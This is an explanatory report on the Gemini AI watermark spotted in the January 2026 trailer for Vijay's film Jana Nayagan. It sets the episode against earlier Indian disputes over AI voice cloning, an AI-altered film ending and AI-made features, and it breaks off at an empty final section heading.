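# The Google Gemini watermark in the trailer for Vijay's film Jana Nayagan

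## The film, the trailer and the technology in brief

On 3 January 2026, viewers of the trailer for *Jana Nayagan*, a Tamil action film starring Vijay, noticed a small star-shaped mark in the corner of one shot. It was the watermark of Gemini, Google's artificial intelligence software. By the next morning the mark was gone from the official trailer, but screenshots of it were already circulating on social media.

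### Vijay and his last film

C. Joseph Vijay is one of the biggest stars of Tamil cinema, the film industry of the southern Indian state of Tamil Nadu. He began as a child actor in 1984, in a film his father directed, according to Dawn's *Indian film star sworn in as Tamil Nadu's chief minister* (2026), and he took his first lead role in 1992. *Jana Nayagan* (roughly "The People's Hero") is his 69th film as a lead. Fans call him Thalapathy, Tamil for "leader" or "general", and the film's working title was *Thalapathy 69* until January 2025.

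The film is also meant to be Vijay's last. On 2 February 2024 he announced a political party, Tamilaga Vettri Kazhagam (TVK). In a statement quoted in The Quint's *Actor Vijay Launches New Political Party, Names It 'Tamilaga Vettri Kazhagam'*, he said the party would not contest that year's national election and aimed to win the 2026 Tamil Nadu state assembly election. He said he would finish one film he had already agreed to and then devote himself to politics.

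Vijay's party, TVK, had precedents in Tamil Nadu. Deccan Herald pointed out in the week of the trailer that M. G. Ramachandran and J. Jayalalithaa both went from Tamil cinema to the office of chief minister, the head of the state government. So people watched Vijay's farewell film for its politics as well as its fights. South First's *With Jana Nayagan, Vijay exits 33-year cinema career to focus on TVK* (2025), published five days before the trailer, said the film was widely seen as a campaign vehicle, with the election months away. Tamil Nadu voted on 23 April 2026, less than four months after the trailer. TVK won 108 of the 234 seats, more than any other party, and Vijay took office as chief minister on 10 May at the head of a coalition.

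All this gave the trailer a very large and partly unfriendly audience, which was very likely to notice a slip that might have been missed in a smaller film's trailer. ETV Bharat's *Jana Nayagan* (2026) quoted one post that mocked the Gemini mark and another that said Vijay could never match the "aura" of Balakrishna, a star of the neighbouring Telugu-language industry.

### The makers and the money

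H. Vinoth wrote and directed *Jana Nayagan*. KVN Productions, a Bengaluru company founded by Venkat K. Narayana, produced the film, its first in Tamil. Pradeep E. Ragav edited it, Sathyan Sooryan was the cinematographer and Monesh H supervised the visual effects. Filming ran from October 2024 to August 2025, mostly in and around Chennai.

Part of the story comes from *Bhagavanth Kesari*, a 2023 Telugu film by Anil Ravipudi with Balakrishna in the lead. Vijay plays a former police inspector who raises a dead friend's daughter and wants her to join the army. Vinoth's version adds an arms dealer, an invented African country and an army of remote-controlled combat robots, which required a lot of effects work. On the evening of the trailer's release, the makers were still not calling the film a remake, and Vinoth asked people to wait until the first show had ended for an answer (The Hollywood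 Reporter India, *Vijay's 'Jana Nayagan' Trailer Draws Record Views*, 2026). The producer of *Bhagavanth Kesari* confirmed the remake the following week, and in July Vinoth put the overlap at half. The arguments over the remake and the Gemini watermark began within hours of each other, often among the same people, and both were about how much care and originality had gone into Vijay's farewell film.

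Every published figure for the film's budget is an estimate, and the estimates range from ₹300 crore to ₹500 crore (3 to 5 billion rupees, or very roughly $32 million to $53 million). Pratidin Time's *Thalapathy Vijay's Jana Nayagan* gave ₹300 crore, qualified with "reportedly". Deccan Chronicle's *Jana Nayagan Actors' Remuneration* cited industry estimates of close to ₹380 crore. Deccan Herald's *'Rookie Mistake'* (2026), a report on the watermark, gave ₹400 crore.

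The ₹500 crore figure has two sources. Ali gave it as the estimated budget in *'Jana Nayagan' Producer K Venkat Narayana on Vijay*, an interview from the week of the film's release. Months earlier, while seeking permission to release the film, the producers had cited an investment of that size before the Madras High Court. NDTV reported that the judges said the sum did not entitle them to relief. Because the producers were claiming financial harm, they had reason to quote the largest figure they could defend, and "investment" may cover more than the cost of making the film.

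Disappointed fans asked how a ₹400 crore production could let the mistake through. But the total budget is a poor guide to what the effects team had to spend. If Deccan Chronicle's figures are right, Vijay's fee of around ₹220 crore took more than half the money, leaving about ₹160 crore for the rest of the cast, the crew, the sets, the stunts and the effects.

### The trailer

KVN announced the trailer on 1 January with an Instagram poster that gave the release time as 6.45 pm on Saturday 3 January, according to DT Next's *Vijay-starrer 'Jana Nayagan' trailer to drop on January 3*. The trailer, which runs for 2 minutes and 52 seconds, went up on YouTube in Tamil, Telugu and Hindi. The film is called *Jana Nayakudu* in Telugu and *Jan Neta* in Hindi, and some posts and reports use those names. A news agency report from Chennai, carried by ThePrint, described fans gathering outside cinemas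 there and in Madurai to pour milk over posters and cut-outs of Vijay, a form of ritual homage.

Some accounts put the trailer launch in the wrong place. NDTV (2026), for example, described a six-hour event in Malaysia as the trailer launch. That event was the audio launch, where an Indian film's makers present its songs. It took place on 27 December 2025 at the Bukit Jalil stadium in Kuala Lumpur, before about 100,000 people, and Vijay confirmed on stage that he was leaving cinema. The trailer came out online a week later.

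Reports differ on how many views the trailer received in its first day. The Hollywood Reporter India reported close to a million views across the three language versions in the first half hour, along with the producers' claim that no Tamil trailer had reached five million faster. Bollywood Hungama gave a figure of 30 million for the first 24 hours. Kerala Kaumudi's *Pongal clash intensifies; Parasakthi trailer trumps Vijay's Jananayagan to script new record* (2026) gave 39 million and said the rival film *Parasakthi* held the record for a Tamil trailer, with 40 million. A count combining all three languages reached 83.7 million, which would give Vijay's film the record.

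The Week's *'Jana Nayagan' trailer* (2026) reported a far lower figure than any of these, nearly 30 lakh (3 million) views in just under a day. That is hard to reconcile with the producers' claim of five million on the first evening. The Week seems to have confused lakh with million, though it may have counted a single upload. The other figures probably differ from one another because some cover one language and some cover three. Even by the lower of those figures, the trailer had tens of millions of views within a day of its release.

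The film was due in cinemas on 9 January, six days after the trailer, in time for the harvest festival of Pongal, a major date for Tamil film releases. It missed that date because it had no certificate. Indian cinemas may show a film only after the Central Board of Film Certification (CBFC), a government body, has certified it for a particular audience, ranging from all ages to adults only. KVN had submitted *Jana Nayagan* on 18 December, and the film was still with the board when the trailer came out. An examining committee watches a film first and recommends a category and any cuts. The board's chairperson can then send it to a second panel, the revising committee, and did so here after a complaint about the film's content. The dispute kept the film out of cinemas until 23 July.

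### How a trailer is put together

The trailer for a big Indian release may not be a short version of a finished film, and the film's editor may not have made it. In *The Exact Science of Cutting Trailers*, Menon (2025) interviewed freelance editors who work almost entirely on trailers, and traced the practice of hiring them back less than a decade. Before that, the film's editor usually cut the trailer too.

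Work on a trailer now starts months before the film's release. Anoop Vilakkadan, who has cut trailers for Hindi, Tamil and Malayalam films, told Menon that the trailer is sometimes ready before the film's edit is locked, that is, before the director and editor stop changing which shots to use and how long each one runs. An editor working that early has to use whatever version of a shot exists, including effects shots that will later be improved or discarded. A shot in the trailer may therefore look different in the film or never appear in it.

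Several people may have worked on the trailer. In Mumbai, studios hire companies with teams of 30 or more editors to plan a trailer campaign. The team behind the Hindi film *Deva* went through 21 editors and hundreds of variations before choosing a trailer. Vilakkadan had heard of trailers that took the opening shot from one editor's version, the hero's entrance from another and the action montage from a third. Trailer editors are seldom named in the credits.

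Vilakkadan's unwritten rules for a major film's trailer allow no shot longer than two or three seconds and not one second of silence. At that rate, a trailer as long as the one for *Jana Nayagan* would have about 55 to 90 shots. He described the work as a constant fight against the clock to deliver several versions of the same trailer, which makes it easier to see how everyone could miss a small mark in one corner. But he also said that a single second of a trailer can lead to hour-long discussions, and Menon estimated that a badly cut trailer costs a big film ₹10 crore to ₹20 crore of its opening weekend. So people do look closely at trailers before release, though they may be watching the star and the rhythm rather than the bottom right-hand corner.

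All of this is general practice. Ragav is credited as the editor of *Jana Nayagan*, but this does not show who cut the trailer or who supplied the shot with the mark. When the trailer appeared, filming had been over for more than four months and the film was already with the CBFC, so most of its images were probably close to final. The composer, Anirudh Ravichander, had said in December that the sound mix was still under way.

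### Effects, generated images and watermarks

Much of the argument that followed depended on three terms that people use loosely. The broadest is visual effects, or VFX, which covers any image that someone creates or alters after filming, by any method. For example, an actor performs in front of a green sheet, and an artist later replaces the green with a burning city. Removing a safety wire from a stunt is also a visual effect, though viewers won't notice it if the artist does it well.

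One way to make the new material is with computer-generated imagery, or CGI. To put a combat robot on screen, artists build a three-dimensional model of it in software, give it surfaces such as scratched metal, animate its movements and place virtual lights around it. The computer then calculates what a camera would see in each frame, a step called rendering. The work takes skilled people and a lot of time, but it gives them control. If the director wants the robot to turn its head a little later, an animator can change just that movement.

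Generative AI is software that produces new images, video, sound or text from a request in ordinary language or a picture supplied by the user. Its developers train it on an enormous number of existing examples, from which it learns patterns that link words to shapes, textures and light. A user can type a description of a robot in a ruined street and get a finished picture in well under a minute. There is no 3D model of the robot to turn around or light differently, so the user has to ask again to change something, and other details may change too. Gemini is the name of both Google's family of generative AI models and the app people use to make and edit images with them.

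These categories overlap. A single visual effects shot can combine a generated background with a real actor and a CGI robot. Generated images can look convincing and CGI can look crude, so a shot that seems fake may have come from either, or from combining the two in a hurry. A shot's appearance is therefore weak evidence that AI was used, but most complaints about AI in films rely on appearance alone.

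In this case viewers could point to something more definite, a watermark, which is a mark added to a picture to show where it came from. Photo agencies print their names across preview images, and television channels keep a logo in the corner of the screen. The Gemini app puts a four-pointed star in the bottom right-hand corner of the images people make with it. In the trailer the star was small and the shot was short. One viewer called it a "blink and you miss it moment" in a post on the social network X that NDTV reproduced.

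## AI in Indian films before January 2026

Several disputes about AI in Indian films preceded the one over the Gemini watermark in January 2026. Some were about whether the person whose face or voice a film used, or that person's family, had consented. Others were about who has the right to change a completed film, or about the fear that software would do work that producers used to pay people to do. One film could set off more than one of these disputes, and a film-maker who could answer objections about consent might still have no good answer to those about replacing workers.

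Many uses of AI caused no controversy. Open Magazine's *Lights…Camera… Prompt!*, an overview from August 2025, described Indian crews routinely using AI to develop scripts, draw storyboards, clean up footage and dub dialogue. For the 2023 Kannada-language thriller *Ghost*, the director M. G. Srinivas had an Iranian effects firm make the star, Shiva Rajkumar, look younger, and cloned his voice for the dubs in four other languages. The sound designer T. Udaya Kumar said in The Hollywood Reporter India's *From Shah Rukh Khan to Vijay* that his team had used AI to create a special voice for the trailer of the 2024 Tamil film *Kanguva*.

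### The dead singers in *Lal Salaam*

On 29 January 2024 the record label Sony Music South announced that a new song, "Thimiri Yezhuda", used the voices of two dead singers, Bamba Bakya and Shahul Hameed. A. R. Rahman had composed it for *Lal Salaam*, a Tamil film featuring the star Rajinikanth. A start-up called Timeless Voices supplied an AI model of each voice, which is software trained on recordings of a person to produce new singing in their voice. According to Udayavani's *Took permission, sent deserving remuneration* (2024), the song's credits name both men as playback singers, who record a film's songs for actors to mime.

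Rahman had worked with both singers. When people objected, he replied on X that his team had asked the families' permission and paid them. A listener quoted in Oneindia's *'Lal Salaam': AR Rahman Brings Back Legendary Voices To Life Through AI* still called the song a "dangerous precedent" and preferred the singers' existing recordings. Onmanorama (2024) reported another complaint, that recreated voices would leave fewer openings for the present generation of singers, which the families' permission and payment do not address.

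Six months later, Kotwani (2024) reported in the newspaper mid-day that the families thought the payment fair and valued hearing the voices again even more. But a family's permission is not the same as the singer's, as Open Magazine pointed out, and composers could go on using a dead singer's voice for decades.

The family of another dead singer, S. P. Balasubrahmanyam, accused the makers of the Telugu film *Keedaa Cola* of not asking permission before recreating his voice with AI. They sent a legal notice demanding an apology, compensation and royalties, according to *SP Balasubrahmanyam's Family Takes Legal Action Over Unauthorized AI Voice Recreation* (2024), an entry in the OECD's AI incident database.

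Living singers went to court to stop AI imitations. In July 2024 the Bombay High Court issued an order protecting Arijit Singh, one of India's most popular playback singers, who had complained about AI tools that exploited his voice, name and mannerisms. *Raanjhanaa on the Big Screen (Again)* (2025), a post on the Indian intellectual property law blog SpicyIP, called the order a significant step for personality rights, which let people control the commercial use of their identity. The same court gave the veteran singer Asha Bhosle interim protection against voice cloning in 2025, according to the OECD's *Bombay High Court Restrains AI Voice Cloning and Image Misuse* (2025).

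### Vijay's previous film

Vijay had already starred in a film that used a good deal of this technology. *The Greatest of All Time*, directed by Venkat Prabhu, came out on 5 September 2024, sixteen months before the *Jana Nayagan* trailer. It features a digitally younger Vijay and recreates the likeness of one dead performer and the voice of another.

Vijay plays both a father and his grown-up son. For the son, the crew filmed a stand-in, and Vijay then recorded the lines in a thinner voice. Udaya Kumar, the film's sound designer, adjusted the recording until it resembled Vijay's voice in the 1995 film *Deva*. The effects artists replaced the stand-in's face with a younger version of Vijay's, using the altered recording to match the lip movements.

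Opinions differ on whether de-ageing counts as AI. Haresh Hingorani of the effects company Red Chillies VFX told The Hollywood Reporter India that de-ageing is a precise commercial process, unlike "AI-generated imagery", which in his view film-makers often use for novelty. Aneesh Kutti, another effects specialist, called it "completely VFX work" but added that AI now offers new ways of doing it. Effects companies sell skilled labour, so they have a reason to distinguish de-ageing from AI.

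Vijay took part, so consent was not an issue, but people objected to how the younger face looked. When the song "Spark" showed it clearly in August 2024, X users responded with memes and sarcasm, South First reported. The face looked better in the trailer later that month, and Prabhu confirmed that the criticism had led to the change. Vijay's audience had therefore already criticized the digital images in one of his films before its release, and had seen the makers respond.

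The film's second digital figure was Vijayakanth, a Tamil star and politician who died in December 2023. His widow, Premalatha, is general secretary of his party, the DMDK. She said in April 2024 that Prabhu had asked her permission to recreate her husband with AI, according to South First's *AI-generated Vijayakanth to regale audiences in Vijay's 'GOAT'* (2024). In July, however, she said that nobody had yet obtained permission to use Vijayakanth in films through AI, and asked film-makers to stop announcing such plans without permission, according to DT Next's *Refrain from using Vijayakanth in films through AI*. Asian Voice's *Premalatha Vijayakanth warns against AI use of late actor Vijayakanth* (2024) reported that her statement confused fans, because she had earlier confirmed the appearance and said she could not refuse Vijay's team.

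The two positions may be compatible. She could have agreed in conversation in April without signing anything, or aimed the July warning at other producers. Vijay and the film's team visited her in August, and South First reported then that she had responded positively to Prabhu's request. The short scene stayed in the film, and a living actor, K. Manikandan, supplied the voice. Oddly, the July statement told film-makers to get permission to use the dead actor's face from the DMDK, a political party.

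"Chinna Chinna Kangal", released on Vijay's 50th birthday in June 2024, is a duet between him and an AI version of the playback singer Bhavatharini's voice. She had died of cancer on 25 January that year. Her brother, Yuvan Shankar Raja, composed the song. In a post that Mathrubhumi (2024) reproduced, he wrote that he had thought of recording her once she left hospital, and learned of her death an hour later. The Auteur's press release *Krishna Chetan's 'Timeless Voices' start-up brings to life late singer Bhavatharini's voice* credits the AI voice to the company that made the *Lal Salaam* voices. The case is about as sympathetic as a posthumous one can be, because a close relative made the decision and the part was meant for her. But Raja described his own hope of recording her and did not say that she had agreed to an AI version.

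### The new ending of *Raanjhanaa*

The next big dispute was over a finished film, Aanand L. Rai's Hindi romance *Raanjhanaa* (2013). In the original ending, the hero, Kundan, played by the Tamil star Dhanush, dies. On 1 August 2025 the film's producer, Eros International, re-released the Tamil dub, *Ambikapathy*, in Tamil Nadu cinemas with an ending altered by AI. Kundan now wakes up in a hospital bed, according to The Hollywood Reporter India's *Dhanush Criticises Altered 'Raanjhanaa' Climax* (2025). In a statement to Homegrown's *The Death Of Creative Autonomy?*, Eros maintained that a human team had directed the ending and used AI as an assistive tool.

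Nobody had asked Rai about the new ending, and an executive at his production company told Open Magazine that they found out by chance, from social media posts about two weeks before the release. Rai accepted that Eros owned the film and could make more money from it. In The Hollywood Reporter India's *Aanand L Rai On AI-Altered Ending of 'Raanjhanaa'*, he argued that in a tragedy, an actor who knows the character will die plays every scene with that knowledge, so a new last scene changes the meaning of all the earlier ones. He said he would have understood the change if audiences had rejected the original climax, but they had loved it. He wanted future contracts to forbid producers from altering a locked film, with AI or by any other means, unless the director and writer agreed.

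Two days after the release, Dhanush wrote in a statement that the new ending had "stripped the film of its very soul" and that Eros had gone ahead despite his "clear objection". Eros replied that its representative had discussed the changes with Dhanush's team and received "no formal objection" (The Hollywood Reporter India, *'Raanjhanaa': Eros Says 'No Formal Objection' Was Communicated By Dhanush's Team*, 2025). Both statements could be accurate if his team objected in conversation but not in writing.

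Eros argued that it owned the copyright, had labelled the new version clearly and had left the original available. Deccan Herald described audiences whistling and cheering in the cinemas. Eros was also in a separate dispute with Rai. According to The Quint, it had accused his company of marketing his next film as part of the "world of Raanjhanaa" without the rights. Rai was worried about other films as well as his own, and he had reason to be, because the head of Eros's parent group called the new ending a "baby step" and said the company was considering similar treatment for its library of more than 3,000 releases.

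SpicyIP concluded that Rai might feel wronged but that his legal claim was "a non-starter". India's Copyright Act lets authors object to a distortion of their work that harms their honour or reputation, even after they have sold the rights. But SpicyIP explained that under the same Act the author of a film is its producer. A 2010 proposal to make the principal director a joint author failed, and courts in Bombay and Delhi have since refused to extend these moral rights to directors.

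Contracts usually weaken the director's position further. Jain (2025) found in *Raanjhanaa Reimagined* that producers commonly claim the right to exploit a film in any "future mode", which covers technology that did not exist when the artist signed. One lawyer had started advising clients to refuse any use of AI in their work, and another expected contracts to keep favouring producers.

Jain also spoke to Senthil Nayagam, founder of a Chennai AI company, who thought the outrage was misplaced. He argued that film-makers already cut different versions for different countries' censors and that dubbing changes the dialogue. That is true, but those changes adapt a film to a market and rarely reverse the hero's death. Without AI, Eros would probably have needed Dhanush to come back and act the scene, and he could have refused.

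### Films sold as AI-made

In 2025 several producers began to advertise AI as their films' main attraction. *Love You*, a Kannada feature, was among the earliest and cheapest of these films. S. Narasimhamurthy, a temple priest in Bengaluru, made it with Nuthan, a graphic artist who handled the software. The film is wholly AI-generated and has no human cast. The CBFC certified it on 22 April 2025, according to The Week's *How a Kannada priest set out* (2025).

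The two men who made *Love You* used about 30 AI tools and spent ₹10 lakh (1 million rupees) on licences. Some reports gave that as the cost of the whole film, which leaves out months of their own work. Pinkvilla's *Bengaluru priest makes world's first AI film in Kannada* reported that Narasimhamurthy planned to show it on a single screen at first, to claim a record as the world's first AI-generated feature. The film probably did not take work from a crew, because two people with that budget could hardly have hired one.

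*Chiranjeevi Hanuman – The Eternal*, a film about the Hindu god Hanuman, got a much angrier reception. The established production company Abundantia Entertainment announced it in August 2025 with a partner from the Collective Artists Network group. They billed it as India's first AI-generated feature for cinemas, although *Love You* already had its certificate. In a post quoted by NDTV, the director Vikramaditya Motwane asked who needed writers and directors when a film was "Made in AI".

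Another director, Anurag Kashyap, objected specifically to the role of Vijay Subramaniam, head of the talent agency Collective. Subramaniam earns money by finding work for actors, writers and directors, and was now producing a film that might do without them. Kashyap wrote that any artist with a spine should question Subramaniam or leave the agency, according to Pinkvilla's *Anurag Kashyap slams AI film Chiranjeevi Hanuman, calls producers 'spineless and cowardly'*. The film later missed its planned release date in spring 2026.

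Subramaniam answered the critics after the streaming service JioHotstar released his AI-made series *Mahabharat: Ek Dharmayudh*, a version of the ancient Indian epic, in autumn 2025. In The Hollywood Reporter India's *Vijay Subramaniam on AI 'Mahabharat'*, he said that 130 to 140 people had worked on it, including writers, directors and sketch artists, and compared the process to making an animated film. He said the hard parts were keeping a character's appearance consistent and getting the dialogue and emotion right.

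He also said the series would have cost ₹150 crore to ₹200 crore by ordinary methods, and that AI cuts the cost of production "on the ground" to about a hundredth. A hundredth of the whole budget would be at most ₹2 crore, or around ₹1.5 lakh for each person on the crew with nothing left for software, so he must have meant only part of the cost, perhaps sets and filming. He declined to discuss the actual budget.

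Other supposedly AI-made films also needed people. For *Naisha*, a Hindi romance still in production in 2025, Vivek Anchalia used human composers and voice actors, and filmed real performers so that software could transfer their movements to the generated characters. He told ThePrint (*Pouty heroines, perfect palaces*) that the film cost less than 5 per cent of the ₹70 crore a conventional version might have cost. But faces changed mid-scene, and the tools improved so quickly that he had to redo finished scenes to keep up. The makers of *Maharaja in Denims*, another AI feature, found that models trained mostly on Western pictures had trouble with Indian faces and turbans.

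### Whose work disappears

Subramaniam's defence was that new technology always creates more jobs than it removes. As one example, he said film composers once hired orchestras of 80 or 90 musicians, then software took over and nobody complained on behalf of the violinists. This example weakens his argument, because much of the orchestral work presumably disappeared.

Crew members were less relaxed. The cinematographers Sanket Shah and Siddharth Vasani told Jain they expected to lose about a fifth of their work, because advertisers were already making films with AI. Shah thought production designers, who plan a film's sets and overall look, were "almost obsolete". These are two people's impressions. Both men were keen on the technology, and Shah had used it to generate supplementary footage, the short cutaway shots that an editor puts between the main ones. The director Karan Darra now made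 his own storyboard images with AI, where he would once have hired someone.

Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won some limits on its use. An Indian supporting actor who spoke to Jain anonymously did not expect anything similar in India, because he said the unions there existed "just on paper". He felt fairly safe himself because hiring him was cheaper than generating him with AI. By that reasoning, stars had more cause to worry because they cost more to hire, although they also had lawyers to protect their interests.

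A single unannounced AI shot, such as the one viewers believed they had found in the *Jana Nayagan* trailer, most directly raises the dispute over AI replacing film workers. Someone could have paid an artist to build that image or a crew to film it. The harm from one shot is small, and the shot alone is not proof that anybody lost work, since an artist already on the payroll may have written the prompt. Such a shot also suited the tools of 2025, because a clip of two or three seconds does not need to keep a face consistent across a whole film, which the makers of AI feature films struggled to do.

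The shot raises a question of consent only if it copies a recognisable person who had not agreed. Rai's complaint about control applies only if someone inserted the shot against the director's wishes, since film-makers are otherwise free to choose images for their own unreleased film. The shot also differed from earlier uses of AI because it was unannounced. Rahman's label announced the recreated voices in *Lal Salaam*, Eros advertised its new ending, and the makers of *Love You* and *Chiranjeevi Hanuman* used AI as the selling point. When a shot is unannounced, viewers have to find out for themselves that it was made with AI, and they may reasonably wonder how many other shots were too.

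## The watermark is noticed and removed, 3 to 6 January 2026

### From Saturday evening to Monday

KVN had scheduled the trailer for 6.45 pm on Saturday 3 January. At 10.17 that night, The Hollywood Reporter India reported on the early view counts and the remake rumours but did not mention a watermark.

Viewers on X were quicker, and the earliest posts about the mark that news outlets reproduced are dated 3 January. One person asked whether the makers had really used Gemini or the logo was there by mistake, and another posted the pun "JanAI nayagan". The reproduced posts don't show the time, so it is unclear who saw the mark first. The date may also be slightly off. ETV Bharat reproduces a post, also dated 3 January, in which KVN announced 53.5 million views in six hours, but six hours after the release it was already Sunday, 4 January, in India. Either KVN rounded up the hours, or the dates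 follow a time zone further west and some of the "Saturday" posts were made early on Sunday in India.

The first known press report, 123telugu's *Jana Nayagan Trailer Controversy* (2026), appeared at 7 am on Sunday and described the mark as still visible in the trailer. At 10.09 am, Sharma's *Internet Spots Google Gemini AI Logo In Thalapathy Vijay's Jana Nayagan Trailer* (2026), in the Free Press Journal, reported that it had gone. If both reports were accurate when published, the makers removed the mark between those times. But the 123telugu writer may have worked from a screenshot, so it is safer to say only that they removed it before 10.09 am.

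KVN did not announce the change, and exactly what it did is unclear. Sharma thought the makers might have "quietly replaced or corrected the visual". NDTV printed two screenshots, one with the mark and one captioned as without it. These suggest that KVN kept the shot and removed only the star, though NDTV did not say so.

By then the removal could do little good, because screen recordings of the original had spread across X, as LatestLY (2026) reported on Sunday afternoon. The story had also reached Nepal, where Kantipur's *Controversy after the AI logo was seen in the trailer* (2026) reported the same day that the official version was clean but the old clip was still going viral. Anyone who checked the official trailer after the removal would have found no watermark and had to rely on other people's copies. Those copies are credible because separate users pointed to the same corner at the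 same second, and the makers are not known to have disputed them.

Just after midnight on Monday, *'Jana Nayagan' Trailer Uses Gemini AI Footage* (Kanchwala, 2026) highlighted an especially widely shared post by the account Varma_Tweetz. The post showed a series of frames from the trailer with the remark "Using gemini ai for remake movie too", which combined the two complaints about the film. On Monday morning, the marketing news site Storyboard18 reported that Google Gemini had become a trending topic. Its article, *Google Gemini watermark sparks online backlash* (2026), had more about AI in film-making than about Vijay.

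Coverage continued into the week, and NDTV soon linked its watermark story to one about a more serious problem, the film's trouble with the censors before its planned Friday release.

### The shot

About 23 seconds into the trailer, a small four-pointed star is visible at the bottom right of a shot in which somebody handles a gun. Reports agree on the star's timing and position but on little else.

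| Report | Person | Weapon | When the mark appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123telugu | A man | Holds a machine gun | During the shot |
| Sharma | A man | Holds a machine gun | During the shot |
| LatestLY | "Someone" | Reloads a shotgun | During the shot |
| Kanchwala | A character | Loads a shotgun | During the shot |
| Deccan Herald | "The actor" | Loads a shotgun | During the shot |
| Kantipur | Not stated | Gun of unstated type, during loading | During the shot |
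| NDTV | A person | Cocks a shotgun | Right after the shot |
| Storyboard18 | A character | Loads a shotgun | Right after the shot |

The weapon was more likely a shotgun than a machine gun. The two reports of a machine gun describe the shot in nearly identical words, and Sharma's came out three hours after 123telugu's, so they are probably one account. Kanchwala wrote "shotgun" in the same newspaper that had published Sharma's report the previous morning. The shotgun reports are not fully independent either, since NDTV and Deccan Herald share a whole sentence about the backlash. NDTV's screenshot captions give the logo's position but do not identify the gun or the person holding it.

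Only Deccan Herald implied that the person was Vijay, and it may have meant this loosely, because the trailer is mostly about him. In the posts that the press quoted, nobody complained about an AI-generated Vijay. Viewers who had mocked his digitally altered face in *The Greatest of All Time* would surely have mentioned another one. The person in the shot was probably someone else, or not recognisable.

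NDTV and Storyboard18 placed the mark just after the gun is loaded, which would put it in the next image. Most other accounts placed it in the same shot as the gun. Storyboard18 also wrote of a "single frame", but one frame of film lasts a twenty-fourth of a second, and hardly anyone would have noticed a small star in the corner of it. Onmanorama's *'Did they forget to crop it?'* placed the mark between the 23rd and 24th seconds, which fits a short shot much better. People posting about the trailer often used "frame" to mean "shot".

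Storyboard18 also called the video a teaser. In Indian film publicity, a teaser is usually a shorter clip released before the trailer, but Storyboard18 was describing the full trailer of 3 January. The watermark probably appeared in the Hindi version as well as the Tamil one, since one of the posts dated that day used the Hindi title, *Jan Neta*.

### What people objected to

The press based its account of the public reaction on a few dozen posts on X and some comments on Reddit, several of which repeated the same complaint. LatestLY quoted an account called Cinee Worldd as saying that using AI for "such simple shots" was alarming, while Kanchwala attributed the same words to a different account. LatestLY also seems to have printed one man's complaint about the editor three times, first without his name and then in his Hindi and English versions.

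Both 123telugu and Sharma reported that more people disliked the use of AI than defended it, but neither gave a count. Annoyed or amused people post more than indifferent ones, and fans of rival stars had their own reasons to join in. The posts are therefore a poor guide to how many of the trailer's tens of millions of viewers agreed or even noticed the watermark, though they do show the arguments people made. ETV Bharat described crowds dancing and letting off firecrackers in Madurai on the night of the release.

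Some critics rejected AI in films altogether. BollywoodShaadis' *Jana Nayagan Faces Backlash As Netizens Spot AI Logo In Film's Trailer* quotes one user who wrote, "AI doesn't belong in movies," and wanted people to call out anyone using it in mainstream media. A Reddit user quoted by Sharma hated film-makers who looked for an easier way, and thought such directors deserved to lose their own jobs to AI.

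Headlines quoted the phrase "an absolute insult" to cinema. NDTV quoted it from a post whose writer attributed the phrase to other people and ended by asking whether AI in trailers was "genius or just embarrassing". Kantipur quoted someone with a different complaint, that the film insulted its audience. A person can think a shot is disrespectful to ticket buyers because it looks poorly made, without believing that AI degrades cinema as an art.

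An objection to all AI would also cover a beautiful generated shot with no watermark. That position is consistent but hard to follow, because Indian crews were already using AI to clean up footage and dub dialogue, and few of the people posting would have wanted to give up every film made this way.

Many others seemed to mind the logo more than the AI. They asked whether the makers had forgotten to edit the trailer, or joked that the production had not paid for the premium version of Gemini. One suggested that KVN could at least have hired good editors and blurred the star. NDTV thought people were really angry that nobody had cared enough to hide the use of AI. Users repeatedly mentioned the estimated ₹400 crore budget and the fact that this was Vijay's last film, with one asking whether it was not "supposed to be grand".

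Removing the watermark before release would have fully satisfied this complaint, but viewers would then have known less about how the makers produced the trailer. A commenter quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *'AI Making Filmmakers Lazy, Careless'* came close to this point by sarcastically saluting the makers for crediting AI.

A third group asked why anyone would need AI for this shot. Loading a gun takes one performer and one prop, which an action film already has. 123telugu reported that people saw a careless dependence on AI for something the crew could have filmed. This complaint is more specific than the other two and harder to answer, because the usual defence of AI is that it makes expensive or impossible images affordable. That defence might apply to an invented African country with an army of robots, but not to a person with a shotgun.

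By January, filming had been over for more than four months. If the trailer's editor had wanted an extra second of gun-loading, the production would have had to bring back a crew, find the right costume and prop, and match the original lighting. Shubh Jain, a fan of Vijay who works with AI, suggested in a post reproduced by NDTV that the makers might have used AI for a "quick pick-up shot", a small missing piece that a crew normally films after the main shoot. The watermark alone does not show how much of the image was generated, although the complaint assumes that all of it was.

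Deccan Chronicle quoted Ram Gopal Varma, a director of Telugu and Hindi films, as saying that "AI is making even the most passionate filmmakers lazy and careless" and that technology was hijacking the creative process. It also reported his warning that AI would be the death of cinema. The newspaper presented these remarks as a response to the watermark, but the words it quoted are about film-makers in general and do not mention Vijay's film or the shot.

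One missed star isn't enough to show the general pattern he argues for. Microphones and crew members strayed into finished shots long before AI existed, and a rushed team can miss a logo from any software. The worry is still reasonable, because AI reduces the effort behind each image. An artist who has spent days on a shot has looked at every corner of it, while somebody who typed a request and got a picture within a minute may not have.

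### The defence

Sharma reported that some loyal fans defended AI as part of how film-making techniques evolve. 123telugu also mentioned these fans, but neither source quoted any of them. ETV Bharat reported that many supporters called the attacks on the trailer unfair and asked people to wait for the film, though they were responding to the remake accusations at least as much as the ones about AI.

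Jain made the fullest case that the shot was nothing unusual. He said big productions were already using AI to make marketing and effects images quickly, and tools like Gemini were becoming the "go-to" for creators under tight deadlines. He seemed more impressed than upset. The deadline was real, and *H Vinoth breaks silence on Jana Nayagan*, from Only Kollywood, described the director as immersed in the final stages of work before the January release. But Jain was relying on the same star-shaped watermark as everyone else. He did not claim to know anyone on the production, and he worked with AI, so he had a professional interest in its spread. He also went too far in saying that AI was "already in the final cut", because a shot in a trailer may never appear in the film.

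Storyboard18 made that last point itself. It had no information about this production, but said film-makers often use AI images as temporary references or placeholders, which effects artists later recreate by conventional means. If that happened here, somebody made a rough version of the gun shot with Gemini, and an editor either exported the trailer before the proper version was ready or picked up the wrong file. That would be an ordinary mistake, since editors assemble trailers from unfinished material. But if a finished version had existed, the makers could have put it in on Sunday morning, and NDTV's screenshots suggest they removed only the watermark.

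The deadline and placeholder arguments could explain how the shot got into the trailer, but neither would satisfy people who thought the makers of such a big film should have had time to finish their own images, or who wanted no AI used at any stage.

### No explanation from the makers or Google

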